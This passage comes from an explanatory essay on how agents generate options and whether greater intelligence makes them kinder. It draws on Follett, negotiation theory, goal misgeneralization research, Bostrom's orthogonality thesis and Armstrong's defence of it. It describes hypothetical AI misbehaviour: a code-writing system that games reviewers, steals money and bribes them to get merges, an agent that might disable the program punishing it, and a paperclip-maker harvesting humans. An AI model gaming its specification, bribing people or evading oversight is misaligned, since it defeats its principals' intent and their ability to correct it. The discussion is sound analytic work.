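# Creative option-finding and the objective it serves

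## How an agent finds options and how it chooses among them

Option-finding is the part of decision-making in which an agent (a person, an organisation or a machine) comes up with possible actions before choosing one. Some people expect agents that get better at this to do less harm, because they will more often see ways to avoid it. Others expect them only to get more of what they already wanted.

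In *Constructive Conflict* (1925), the management theorist Mary Parker Follett describes a disagreement in the Harvard Library. Another reader wanted the window in their room open, and she wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. This satisfied them both, because he only wanted more air and she only wanted to stay out of the north wind.

The quarrel had looked like a choice between his comfort and hers. That was a false dilemma, a choice presented as between two options when others exist. The window next door was a third option, one outside the first two that avoids the harm of both. A third option is benign when the people it affects would accept it.

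An employee competing with a colleague for a promotion may see only two options, outworking his rival or losing, and like neither. He may then think of a third, which is to sabotage the rival's work without being traced. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas, 2025) uses sabotage for a promotion as an example of malevolent creativity, the use of creative ideas to harm others deliberately. The paper distinguishes this from negative creativity, where the harm is careless, as when someone finds an ingenious way to skip office work at his colleagues' expense.

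Much like Follett, the saboteur refused the two courses in front of him and found another that suited him better. The cases differ in whose interests counted. An agent's objective (or goal) is the standard by which it ranks its options, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Outsiders are people whom a choice affects but whose interests are not part of that objective. The rival is an outsider to the saboteur's plan. Even the solution in the library story depends on the next room being empty. If a reader with a bad chest were sitting there and his interests were ignored, the solution would leave him in a draft.

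### Generating, predicting and ranking

To make a choice, an agent generates options, predicts what would follow from each, and ranks the predicted results by its objective. Its option set consists of the courses of action it has thought of and could take.

Research on decisions has mostly ignored how people generate options, because experimenters usually give participants the options. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) tries to address this gap by defining an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action. Having an option is different from wanting it. Someone who hopes to lose weight may think of exercise, a diet and cosmetic surgery without yet intending any of them. The definition also includes actions the person can't actually take, such as visiting a museum on a day when it turns out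 to be closed. More important here, a person who fails to see that an action is possible will never choose it, however good it would have been.

Creativity helps an agent generate more options, though Kalis and colleagues point out that generating options doesn't require novelty. For example, the agent might notice an open window in the next room. Foresight helps the agent predict what each option would lead to. Neither alone gives the agent a standard for ranking the options.

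Better prediction can still change how an agent ranks its options, even when the standard it ranks them by stays the same. Suppose Follett had learned that the draught would reach a man asleep next door. If she cared about his comfort, the plan would rank lower. If she didn't, the ranking would stay the same unless she also expected him to wake up and make trouble.

Some engineers want to build this separation into machines. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of designs with a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world outside it, and a separate safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. In principle, a designer could improve the world model's predictions without changing the safety specification.

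In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues ran nine experiments with 3,972 US residents to find out what brings an option to mind. They distinguish two estimates of how good an action is. A "cached" value is a running average of how well the action has turned out before ("steak is good"). A context-specific value accounts for the current situation ("tonight's guest is vegetarian"). They propose that cached values largely determine which few options come to mind, and that people then judge those options by their context-specific values.

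To separate general liking from suitability to the situation, the researchers asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every dish that had crossed their minds, including those they had rejected at once, and rated each for how much they generally liked it and how well it suited the situation. Of these dishes, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking but only 49% for suitability. General liking was also a much stronger predictor than suitability of whether a dish came to mind. In a later experiment, some participants had to pick a food they disliked. Liked foods came to mind for them over six times as often as disliked foods did for people looking for something they liked.

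Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action took 1 unit, and performing one took 25. The agent could act only once if it evaluated every action, but 41 times, often badly, if it relied on habit alone. In the simulated cases where past value was an imperfect guide to present value, the agent achieved the highest total value by evaluating between 2 and 12 candidates.

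The evidence depends on what participants remembered of their own thinking. The researchers also chose the dental task because usual and present values diverge there, so it tells us little about how often habit misleads people in ordinary life. They grant that people probably alternate between generating a few options and weighing them, deciding each time whether to look for more. Still, the result suggests that what a person has valued before influences which options she thinks of now, so she does not survey the possibilities neutrally. Kalis and colleagues make a similar point about motives. Someone who dislikes films can read the cinema listings on a free afternoon without ever thinking of going.

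Motive also affects when the search stops. *The Third Alternative*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, discusses the argument that parents should keep up the belief in Santa Claus because it gives children a sense of wonder and makes them behave. This argument compares Santa only with doing nothing, and leaves out other things that might supply wonder, such as watching a Space Shuttle launch, and the chance that praise improves behaviour more than presents do. The essay accepts that some false dilemmas are honest mistakes, made because the better option is hard to see, but says others survive because people defending a policy would rather not find a better one, and stop looking once they find something convenient and defensible. It recommends spending five minutes by an actual clock looking for alternatives. More skill at searching should help with the honest mistakes, but it is less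 obvious that it helps someone who hopes the search will fail.

Some dilemmas are real. Follett told her audience never to be "bullied by an 'either-or'", but she claimed only that something better than the two alternatives is often possible. She was careful not to deny that life contains tragedy.

### The specified, the intended and the actual objective

So far each agent has had only its own objective. The problem is harder when an agent acts on behalf of a principal, a person or body that has to communicate what it wants. The specified objective is the one literally stated in the instructions, rules or score. The intended objective is what the people who wrote them wanted. The agent's actual objective may differ from both.

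People misread one another's objectives long before machine learning existed. Follett recalled a wage dispute in Massachusetts in which the lowest-paid women earned about $8 or $9 a week and their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could seriously expect to get that much at once, so the employers still did not know what the women thought they should have. She advised finding the real demand behind the stated one, and added that people sometimes conceal their underlying motive on purpose and sometimes don't know it themselves.

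Part of the difficulty with machines is writing down what the designer wants. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a designer can say fairly precisely which tiles of an online picture test contain a traffic light, but that for many other tasks it is difficult to express the nuances of an intention mathematically.

All three objectives can differ in a single case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical company that trains an AI system to write pull requests, or proposed changes to a program's code. The company wants changes that add requested features. Its programmers mark the better of two proposals, and the company trains the system to score well by those comparisons. But the system ends up with the objective of getting a human to click the "merge" button, which accepts a change. For a long time it writes useful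 code, because useful code gets merged. Once it knows enough about the world, it finds that it can get more merges by stealing money and paying bribes.

Their story turns on the merge button. If we add that a reviewer can overlook a fault, the intended and specified objectives separate as well:

| Proposed change | Does what the company wanted (intended) | Scores well in the comparisons (specified) | Gets merged (actual) |
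|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and well presented | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well presented, with a fault that reviewers miss | No | Yes | Yes |
| Worthless, with a bribe to the reviewer | No | No | Yes |

As long as the system can think of only the sound change, observers can't tell which of these objectives it has. Submitting the faulty change for its score would be specification gaming, which means satisfying the specified objective without achieving the intended one. The bribe doesn't satisfy even the specified objective, but serves a misaligned one, which the agent has but its makers or principal never intended.

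Shah and colleagues call their story quite implausible as a forecast, but they also trained small systems whose actual objectives differed from the specified ones. In one game, an agent gained a point for every apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster ran into it. It could also pick up shields, which scored nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. The researchers trained the agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are valuable. When they let it play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

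The scoring was correct, but several goals fitted what the agent had encountered in training, and it learned one that overvalued shields. When the researchers trained an agent on games of 100 steps, so that it also encountered stretches without monsters, the problem disappeared. They acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce this effect, so the examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. When they attribute a goal to a system, they claim only that its behaviour fits the pursuit of that goal, not that the system has a desire or an inner representation. Much like Follett's employers, an observer must infer a system's actual objective from behaviour that may fit more than one.

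### Intelligence, and three views of what it brings

In most of this debate, "intelligence" means skill at reaching goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition doesn't require an agent to have sensible goals. Bostrom's example is a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he is still intelligent in Bostrom's sense if he is very good at arranging his life so that all his pains fall on Tuesdays.

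Not everyone accepts the definition. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon call skill at reaching given goals "instrumental" intelligence. They contrast it with "general" intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, including reasoning about ethics and about which goals are worth having. Häggström (2021) describes their position in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* but rejects their conclusion.

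Three views of what better option-finding brings are in play:

- Foresight makes agents kinder. An agent that sees further notices more of the harm its plans would do, including harm that would come back to it, and it has more ways round that harm. Much of the damage that people do to one another, on this view, comes from seeing only two bad courses and taking one.
- Option-finding is neutral. A better search turns up better means to whatever the agent already wants, and more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). Other people can count on the results only if their interests are among the things it wants.
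- A mind that invents means will also revise its ends. An agent able to ask whether the two options before it are really the only ones can ask the same about its goal, and a sufficiently able one would give up a goal that didn't survive the question. People who hold this view reject the definition of intelligence as mere skill at reaching goals.

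## The view that wider foresight makes agents kinder

The case for expecting abler agents to do less harm has three premises:

1. Agents do much of their harm because they see no better way to get what they want.
2. More able agents see more ways to get it.
3. Harming others usually costs the agent something too, so an agent that sees a harmless way to the same end will prefer it.

If these assumptions hold, more able agents will tend to do less harm, even if they aren't generous. Suppose a farmer dams a stream to water his fields, which leaves the farm below him dry and makes an enemy of his neighbour. If he works out that a pond would water the fields just as well, he will prefer the pond because it avoids the quarrel.

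J. Storrs Hall holds a stronger version of this view. In *Beyond AI*, he proposes that humans have become better because they have become smarter. He expects AI systems to continue this trend and reach a "hyperhuman morality", since they could understand more than we do and would lack the blind spots of our animal heritage.

Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, sets out a related argument that, other things being equal, we should expect a smarter person to reason better, learn better and know more, including about morality. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Aaronson has also argued that anyone who denies that intelligence and morality are linked in practice can no longer regard education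 as a way of making people morally better.

The historical example is weaker than it looks, because some of those scientists were Jewish and had reason to oppose the regime however clever they were. The example is also about what clever people come to value, while the three premises are about how many ways they see to get what they already value, so a person could accept either argument without the other.

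### Why people miss a better way

Premise 1 is true of at least some harm. The farmer who has never thought of a pond has made an honest mistake, and more ability would help him. Eliezer Yudkowsky allows for this kind of mistake in his essay about Santa Claus on Read the Sequences.

Yudkowsky says that finding a third option begins with a decision to look for one and ends with a decision to accept it, and that most people fail at one of these two steps rather than during the search itself. If he is right, an agent could become much better at searching and still miss most of the harmless options it might have found, because it never started looking or didn't want what it found. His only evidence is his own observation of how people argue, so we can't tell from it how common each failure is.

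Stopping at a convenient answer can also look fair, even to the searcher, because any search with many possible answers has to stop at some point. Someone buying a house, for example, can't compare every house in the city. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who believes he is looking for the policy that does the most good for others. He keeps looking when he finds one that helps them but disadvantages him, and stops when he finds one that suits him.

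A hospital manager who wants to share out weekend shifts fairly might reject three rotas that require him to work Saturdays, each time because there might be a fairer one, and then accept a fourth that leaves his Saturdays free. Because he considered more options, his staff may be worse off than if he had accepted the first rota.

Yudkowsky suggests some questions people can ask to catch this in themselves. Would you be glad to learn of a better alternative to your present policy, or would you feel a flash of reluctance before giving the policy up? When you brainstormed, did you take care not to think of a good option? These questions are about what the searcher wants, and someone very good at inventing options could still give the wrong answers.

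Greater ability should help somewhat even here. An agent that can search quickly has less excuse for stopping early, and may find a harmless option before it can avoid finding one. It will then take that option if it prefers it, which brings us to premise 3.

### Bargains that serve both sides

The best worked example of the argument comes from negotiation. In integrative bargaining, the parties look for a settlement that meets both sides' interests instead of dividing a fixed amount. The open window in the next room of the Harvard Library is a small example.

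Follett distinguished three ways of dealing with a conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives something up. In integration, the solution satisfies both desires, so neither side sacrifices anything. Shutting the library window would have been domination by Follett, and leaving it half open would have been a compromise, with less air for him and some north wind for her.

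Follett argued for integration on practical grounds, not out of kindness. She said domination is the easiest method for the moment but doesn't usually succeed in the long run, and she thought events since the First World War had shown this. After a compromise, people who have given up part of what they want will later try to get the whole of it, so the same conflict keeps returning in other forms. Integration settles that conflict, and the next one can be about something else. If she was right, a negotiator who looks further ahead has a selfish reason to care whether the other side is content.

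People miss such settlements when they hide what they really want, as in the Massachusetts wage dispute, so Follett's first rule was to bring the whole conflict into the open. Opening the window next door is a much easier answer to find once both readers have given their reasons than when they have only said "open" and "shut".

In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and Ury (1991) built a negotiating method on the same distinction, which they call the difference between positions and interests. In their version of the library story, as LitCharts' guide to the book retells it, a librarian thinks of opening a window in the next room. One reader's position is that the window should be open and the other's is that it should be shut, while their interests are the needs and concerns that led them to those positions.

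Fisher and Ury devote a chapter to inventing options for mutual gain. The University of Kentucky's notes on *Getting to YES* list the four obstacles that they identify:

- People judge ideas too early, before they have had time to develop any.
- They search for the single right answer.
- They assume a fixed pie, in which whatever one side gains the other must lose.
- They think that the other side's problem is for the other side to solve.

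The remedies include brainstorming under a rule against criticism, with the opponent if possible, and seating everyone side by side so that they face the problem together. However, the opponent may mistake a stray idea for an offer.

A more able negotiator should have less trouble with the first three obstacles, and an outsider to the quarrel, like the librarian, may hardly notice them. Indifference to the other side's problem is different. Fisher and Ury can treat it as a practical mistake because a negotiator needs the other side to agree. The other side will refuse a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal, so the negotiator has to address their problem too. Fisher and Ury describe their method as "practical, not moral advice", and it works that way for people who need one another's consent.

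In the library, both readers had some power over the window, since either could move it again. If Follett had been able to lock it, she could have been comfortable without finding out what the other reader wanted. She might still have thought of the room next door, but she would have had no selfish reason to look for it. Fisher and Ury give separate chapters to opponents who are more powerful and opponents who won't cooperate. So integrative bargaining is good evidence that third options exist and that skill helps people find them, but weaker evidence about what a skilled agent does when it doesn't need the other side's agreement.

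### Sumner's trend and McCluskey's reply

If ability reliably made agents kinder, we might expect to see this over long periods as well as in single bargains. The economist Scott Sumner thinks we do. He said so in a conversation with the AI researcher Nate Soares at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers, and again in a longer debate, Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (McCluskey, 2025) reports that Sumner sees agents becoming more ethical as they become more intelligent, and that he is cautiously optimistic this will continue when AI systems become smarter than humans.

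McCluskey guesses that Sumner is mainly extrapolating from human history, but thinks that the animal kingdom would give a similar result. Single cells, for example, came to cooperate and formed multicellular organisms. He then splits Sumner's claim in two:

- Entities that cooperate will dominate the world, partly because they have an ethical system at least as advanced as ours.
- Those entities will include humans among the ones they cooperate with.

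He gives the first claim a probability of more than 90% and is much less sure of the second. One can easily be true without the other. For example, the cells of a lion cooperate extremely well with one another, but the lion still kills zebras.

McCluskey's doubt is partly about measurement. We can check whether cooperation has benefited people by fairly objective standards, such as economic output and life expectancy. But we use our current moral standards to judge whether the moral circle (the set of beings whose interests people take into account) has grown in the right direction, so the trend would look about as good if we had been following fashions. He adds that the trend isn't consistent. During his lifetime, parents have increasingly restricted children's freedom to wander, almost as if children were zoo animals whose keepers put safety ahead of happiness. He can imagine an AI treating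 people the same way.

He also doubts that greater intelligence causes kinder treatment. He suggests looking at how humans treat cats and chickens as a possible guide to how beings with very different mental abilities might treat one another. His impression is that greater human intelligence hasn't made this treatment more ethical, although greater wealth has done so weakly. Most people seem to know the ethical objections to factory farming, but what they do about it depends mainly on what it would cost them. If that is right, chickens suffer because people find the known alternatives too expensive, not because nobody can think of any.

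The comparison is informal, and McCluskey presents it as an impression. Sumner could reply that intelligence is what made people wealthy, so that it improved the treatment of animals indirectly. That seems fair, but the improvement would then depend on kindness becoming cheap enough, and on people wanting it at least a little. (Experiments on whether more intelligent people cooperate more, covered in "What studies of people show about ability, motive and honesty", test a narrower version of Sumner's claim.)

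In a second post, *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics*, McCluskey (2025) responds to the longer debate, in which Sumner drew on the philosopher Richard Rorty. Rorty rejected the idea of moral truths that hold independently of history and society. McCluskey takes Sumner to mean that morality can be true only in a weaker sense, which depends on historical circumstances.

Sumner also claimed that an AI would probably be more ethical if its makers failed to align it with their own values than if they succeeded. For example, an AI built by Nazis would have had more empathy with Jews if it hadn't absorbed Nazi values. Our own culture is probably making moral mistakes too, and a wiser AI might correct them. McCluskey thinks this is partly right, but that it probably depends on contradictions within the Nazi moral system. An agent that notices a conflict between two of its principles has a reason to give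 one of them up. It is harder to see why an agent would give up cruel principles that are consistent with each other.

McCluskey also attributes some of the growth in the moral circle to signaling. People sometimes protect animals to show others that they are cooperative, and this has mattered more since people left small towns and began dealing with strangers. Caring for a dog is a better signal than caring for an octopus, partly because dogs can show gratitude and people notice how others treat them. McCluskey sees no obvious reason why a superintelligence would need to send such signals.

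McCluskey uses psychopaths as a test case. He says Sumner's position implies that they cannot empathise because something is missing from their cognition. McCluskey replies that they can empathise but usually choose not to, unless it serves their goals or someone prompts them to. His source is an answer from Perplexity, an AI search service, which is weak evidence for a claim about expert opinion. If the claim is true, it is a serious problem for Sumner, because someone could then understand another person's distress perfectly well and give it no weight.

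McCluskey still finds Sumner's trend weakly reassuring. He thinks uncertainty about where the moral circle is heading should bring a sensible person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe below 90%. Lowering that estimate to 50% or less, he says, requires looking at which goals people are likely to train AI systems to follow.

### Partners and victims

Another defense of premise 3 doesn't rely on any historical trend. A partner is worth more than a victim, because an agent can rob someone once but can trade with them for years. On this argument, a short-sighted agent may take the quick gain, while one that looks further ahead will see the trade it would lose.

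The argument applies even when one side is better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or inspect 20 buildings, while a person can write one report or inspect one building. In the time it takes to inspect one building, the machine could write five reports and the person could write one. If the machine gives the person three reports in exchange for inspecting a building, it saves two reports' worth of its own time, and the person ends up with three reports instead of one. Both are better off than they would be without the trade.

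This holds only if dealing with the other party takes little time. In the example, the two sides have a gain of four reports per inspection to share. If explaining the job and checking the result takes the machine longer than four reports would, no terms will leave both sides better off, and the machine will do the inspection itself.

The more serious difficulty is that comparative advantage compares trading with the other party only to leaving them alone, not to taking what they have. Suppose a landowner's tenants pay him £100 a year, and he could make £300 a year by putting sheep on the same land. Evicting the tenants would cost him £1,000 in legal fees and repairs and bring in an extra £200 a year, so it would pay for itself in five years. A landowner who looks only three years ahead will keep the tenants, but one who looks 20 years ahead will evict them because he expects to gain £3,000.

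More generally, let *v* be what the other party's cooperation is worth to the agent each year, *r* what their resources would be worth each year without them, and *c* the one-off cost of taking those resources. Ignoring interest, taking them pays over *T* years when

(*r* − *v*) × *T* > *c*

If cooperation is worth more than the resources, the left side is negative, and taking them is never worthwhile, however far ahead the agent looks. The gains-from-trade argument is about this case, in which foresight does favour kindness. But if the resources are worth more than the cooperation, looking further ahead makes taking them more attractive, as it does for the landowner who evicts his tenants.

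Yudkowsky has used the same reasoning about AI. In a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan answers point by point, he describes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It wouldn't need to hate people to harm them. They consist of atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean giving up whatever else it could have done with those atoms. Caplan agrees in his reply that AIs are not "automatically nice".

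A defender of the argument could answer that an able agent will also find new ways to make its partners useful. The landowner might hire his tenants as shepherds and earn more than he would from sheep alone. This is possible, and the view relies on third options of this kind. But the same ability also helps an agent find more profitable uses for the land, or a cheaper way to look after the sheep without the tenants. Gains from trade are no reason to think that a partner's value will always grow faster than the value of what the partner has. McCluskey similarly says that whether humans stay in the moral circle depends on things that are hard to predict, including what it costs to deal with them.

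An able agent can also do harm and escape the consequences. The landowner may find a lawyer who can evict the tenants for £200, just as the office saboteur found a way not to get caught. So premise 3 is much less secure when the only consequences for the agent are ones other people can impose, such as retaliation or lost trade, because an agent that gets better at finding options will also get better at avoiding those.

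Suppose instead that the landowner cared what happened to his tenants, and that keeping them in their homes were worth £250 a year to him on top of the rent. They would then be worth £350 a year to him and the sheep only £300, so he would keep the tenants however far ahead he looked and however cheap the lawyer was. Foresight would now help them, because he would also notice less obvious ways his plans might hurt them.

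The argument therefore depends mainly on its third premise, that the agent counts harm to others as a loss. Hall is optimistic, but he doesn't take this for granted in machines. He writes that an AI without a conscience would be "a superhuman psychopath", and that the people who build the first AIs have to choose whether to give them a conscience.

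## The view that option-finding is neutral between goals

Hall's "superhuman psychopath" has great ability and no conscience. Anyone who thinks such an agent could exist accepts the main premise of the neutral view, that an agent's skill at finding means is separate from the ends it pursues.

### Clever villains from Plato to Kant

Plato, Aristotle, Hume and Kant all distinguished cleverness from goodness, but in different ways. Only Hume comes close to today's neutral view.

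In Book VII of Plato's *Republic* (translated by C. D. C. Reeve, 2004), Socrates argues that teachers can't put knowledge into a soul as if they were putting sight into blind eyes. Everyone already has the power to learn, and what matters is where it is directed. He observes that people who are "bad, but clever" see keenly whatever they are looking at. Greater ability makes such people do more harm, he argues, because their sight serves vice: "the sharper it sees, the more evils it accomplishes".

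Plato thought the same people could have turned out well if someone had freed them in childhood from the pull of food and similar pleasures. They would then see the truth as sharply as they now see the objects of their vices. So he doesn't treat all directions as equal. One leads to the form of the good, his name for the source of everything correct and beautiful, and he says nobody can act sensibly without seeing it.

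In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to do what leads to a goal we have set ourselves, and to achieve it. This skill is neutral between goals. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but it is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. He says practical wisdom requires the right goals as well as cleverness, so nobody can have it without being good.

Aristotle also considers a bad man who calculates well and achieves his goal. He grants that this man has in one sense deliberated correctly, although the result is a great evil. The employee who sabotages his rival without being traced is an example. Someone who checked his plan step by step would find no error, because the fault is in its goal. Aristotle thinks that wickedness deceives people about ends, so correcting the bad man's mistake takes good character rather than more cleverness.

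Müller and Cannon draw a similar distinction between instrumental and general intelligence, but general intelligence in their sense requires only that an agent can reason about ends, not that it has the right ones.

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), gave a reason to expect the separation to last however much an agent learns. As Bostrom summarises him, Hume thought that beliefs can't motivate action without some desire. If the landowner from the previous section doesn't care about his tenants, learning that they will have nowhere to go won't by itself stop him from evicting them. On Hume's theory, new knowledge can make an agent kinder only if it bears on something the agent already wants. Aristotle had said something similar ("Intellect itself, however, moves nothing"), but he also thought that there was a correct end for thought to serve.

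Kant begins *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, wit and judgement can do great harm when the will that uses them is bad. He says the same of self-control and calm deliberation, which look more like virtues. "The coolness of a villain" makes him both more dangerous and more abominable in our eyes. An observer who took his calmness as a sign of good intentions would be especially wrong about him.

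A few pages later, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as anyone else because it is good for business, not because he cares about honesty. Kant is concerned with whether such conduct has moral worth, but there is also a practical problem for the customers, since the shopkeeper may overcharge them once he finds a way to do it without hurting his business.

Kant only partly supports the neutral view, because he thinks talents are neutral but reason isn't. In his view, reason can move a person to act without help from any inclination, and its moral law, including the ban on lying, applies to every rational being, not only to humans. Because he accepts that people often fail to do what reason requires, he can believe in this law and still think that cool-headed villains exist.

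### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom extended the old observation about clever villains to every possible mind. He imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. Each point pairs a level of intelligence with a final goal, and his thesis is that an agent could exist with almost any of these pairings. An extremely intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or of calculating the decimals of pi for ever.

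This depends on his definition of intelligence as instrumental rationality, or skill at reaching goals. Some critics reject that definition for reasons discussed in the section "The view that a mind able to invent means will also revise its ends".

Bostrom adds some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent also needs some processing power to use its goal in making decisions. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

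A more serious objection is that some beliefs might motivate anyone who holds them. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post by John Danaher, sets this out. If there are moral facts, and if understanding them makes an agent want to act on them, then a mind that learns enough will become moral whatever it wanted at first. Hume's theory rules this out, but many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom gives three replies that don't rely on it:

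- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever the moral belief makes it want.
- An agent could be extremely good at reaching its goals without ever acquiring the beliefs in question.
- Someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

Danaher expects a committed believer in moral facts to reject the first reply by arguing that moral beliefs are the most likely to override everything else. He finds it hard to imagine a machine of the third sort. He thinks the second reply is the hardest to defeat, although he notes that developers would presumably want their systems to acquire true beliefs. But those systems would mostly need true beliefs about things like markets and molecules. A system may not need to know what is morally right to be useful, and its developers might not even recognise the correct answer if it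 found one.

### Armstrong's narrower version

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. His colleague Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He says the original is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient, for example, would be unlikely to become intelligent. Other goals are too complex for an agent to use, such as one that takes twenty years to check each time. Armstrong excludes both types. He claims only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any of the remaining goals can exist, not that intelligence and goals can vary freely as an agent develops.

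Armstrong begins with agents that are possible in theory. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. We can tie the reward to any goal we can measure, and AIXI will pursue that goal about as successfully as any agent could. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. Armstrong therefore imagines asking a similar super-agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the super-agent would succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the super-agent itself can't be built.

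Armstrong says that anyone who denies this must believe there is some goal that no efficient real-world system could have, so that a human society would fail to build one even if it spent a million years and vast resources trying. That seems hard to believe. However, AIXI is designed to maximise reward, so a critic who thinks real intelligence includes judging one's ends will say that Armstrong has assumed the point in dispute.

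Armstrong next considers possible AI systems of about human ability. Some designs have a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and a programmer could replace one formula with another. Many designs don't have one, and neither do people. For designs without one, Armstrong argues that if any person has ever had a goal, people who can build human-level AI could build one with a similar goal, perhaps by making a digital copy of that person's brain. Humanity has included saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants", so this argument already covers a wide range of goals.

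Armstrong extends the range of possible goals with a thought experiment. A person with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything, and the gun doesn't make him any less intelligent. An AI could have the same structure, with a simple program that measures progress towards a goal and punishes a capable agent for falling short. But the agent aims only to avoid punishment, so if it became better at finding options, it might find that it could disable the program. Armstrong suggests that a humanlike agent would come to adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages do, which would make the threat unnecessary.

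Armstrong's last step concerns superhuman AI, where he thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable. A critic might claim that every superintelligence people design will end up with one of a small set of goals. Armstrong asks us to suppose that the designers have some other goal and know about this tendency. They would want the AI to share their goal, so they would do everything they could to counter it. The critic has to say that they would fail every time, for almost every goal. If designers can't reliably produce the goals they aim at, we could equally expect their mistakes to produce a wider variety of goals. Armstrong admits that this argument is weaker against a more modest critic, who says only that some large categories of goals would be out of reach.

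His argument from oracles bears most directly on option-finding. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If we connected one to a human-level AI whose goal was to make paperclips, the second AI could query it about various actions and choose the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together they would make up a superintelligent paperclip-maker. The same oracle would work just as well if the second AI's goal were to cure diseases. A critic who denies that a superintelligence could have either of these goals would have to say that nobody can build an oracle.

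As described, though, the oracle only predicts. The human-level AI still has to think of the actions to ask about, so the pair might miss a brilliant plan. We can fix this by having the oracle also suggest actions that would lead to a stated result, so that it finds options for whoever asks. A critic might reply that a machine able to do this would also form a view about which requests to grant. Such a machine might turn out that way, but Armstrong needs only one that answers whatever it is asked.

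### Why better search helps only by the agent's own standard

Suppose Armstrong is right that the same search skill can go with different goals. Consider a firm that delivers goods at night. It knows of two routes, one along the main street, which takes 60 minutes and wakes 40 people, and one by the ring road, which takes 80 minutes and wakes 10. A better route-finding program then turns up two more. A back lane takes 50 minutes and wakes 90 people, while a track by the canal takes 70 minutes and wakes nobody. The effect of the program depends on who chooses the route:

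| Who chooses | Choice before the search | Choice after the search |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, which wants the quickest route | Main street: 60 minutes, 40 woken | Back lane: 50 minutes, 90 woken |
| Residents, who want to wake the fewest people | Ring road: 80 minutes, 10 woken | Canal track: 70 minutes, nobody woken |
| Someone with a grudge, who wants to wake the most | Main street: 60 minutes, 40 woken | Back lane: 50 minutes, 90 woken |

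We can put this more generally. Let *A* be the old option set and *B* a larger one that contains everything in *A*. Let *u*(*x*) be the agent's score for option *x*. Then

max *u*(*x*) over *B* ≥ max *u*(*x*) over *A*

because the agent can still choose its old favourite. If *w*(*x*) is another person's score for the same option, nothing similar follows about *w*. The agent's new favourite may be better for that person, worse, or neither.

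The example of the person with a grudge shows that skill at finding options doesn't guarantee a good outcome for other people. Armstrong describes an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate someone else's goal, *w*. It ranks options by −*w*, so whenever a wider search changes its choice, the other person ends up worse off.

The inequality assumes that the agent predicts results correctly, that searching costs nothing and that other people don't react to its having more options. An agent that makes mistakes may do worse with a longer list, because it may pick an option that it has overrated. (The statistician David Blackwell proved a related result about information, which comes up in "When a larger set of options helps people outside the objective".)

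In his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky (1984) expected programmers to stop spelling out procedures and instead tell "intention-understanding programs" what they wanted, leaving the programs to work out how to do it. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, quote his warning that the wider the range of methods we leave to our servants, "the more we expose ourselves to accidents and incidents". Minsky also warned that we may not discover that they have misinterpreted our goals until it is too late to turn back. He mentioned the Sorcerer's Apprentice and *The Monkey's Paw*, two stories in which people get what they asked for and regret it.

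Suppose you ask an assistant to get you to the airport as soon as possible, but forget to add "without breaking the law". The omission hardly matters if he can only call a taxi or look up a train, but it matters more if he can also steal a car or phone in a bomb threat to delay the flight. Each new method is another way he might do what you said but not what you wanted. The extra methods may also include a better way of doing what you meant, so Minsky's warning is about exposure to accidents and doesn't imply that more methods make things worse on average. An assistant who understood and shared your wishes would use the extra methods to help you.

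Minsky doubted that people could solve the problem just by expressing themselves more clearly, because they often don't have one clear set of wishes to express. He joked that someone given three wishes by a genie might use the first wish to ask what they wanted most.

### Which combinations are likely

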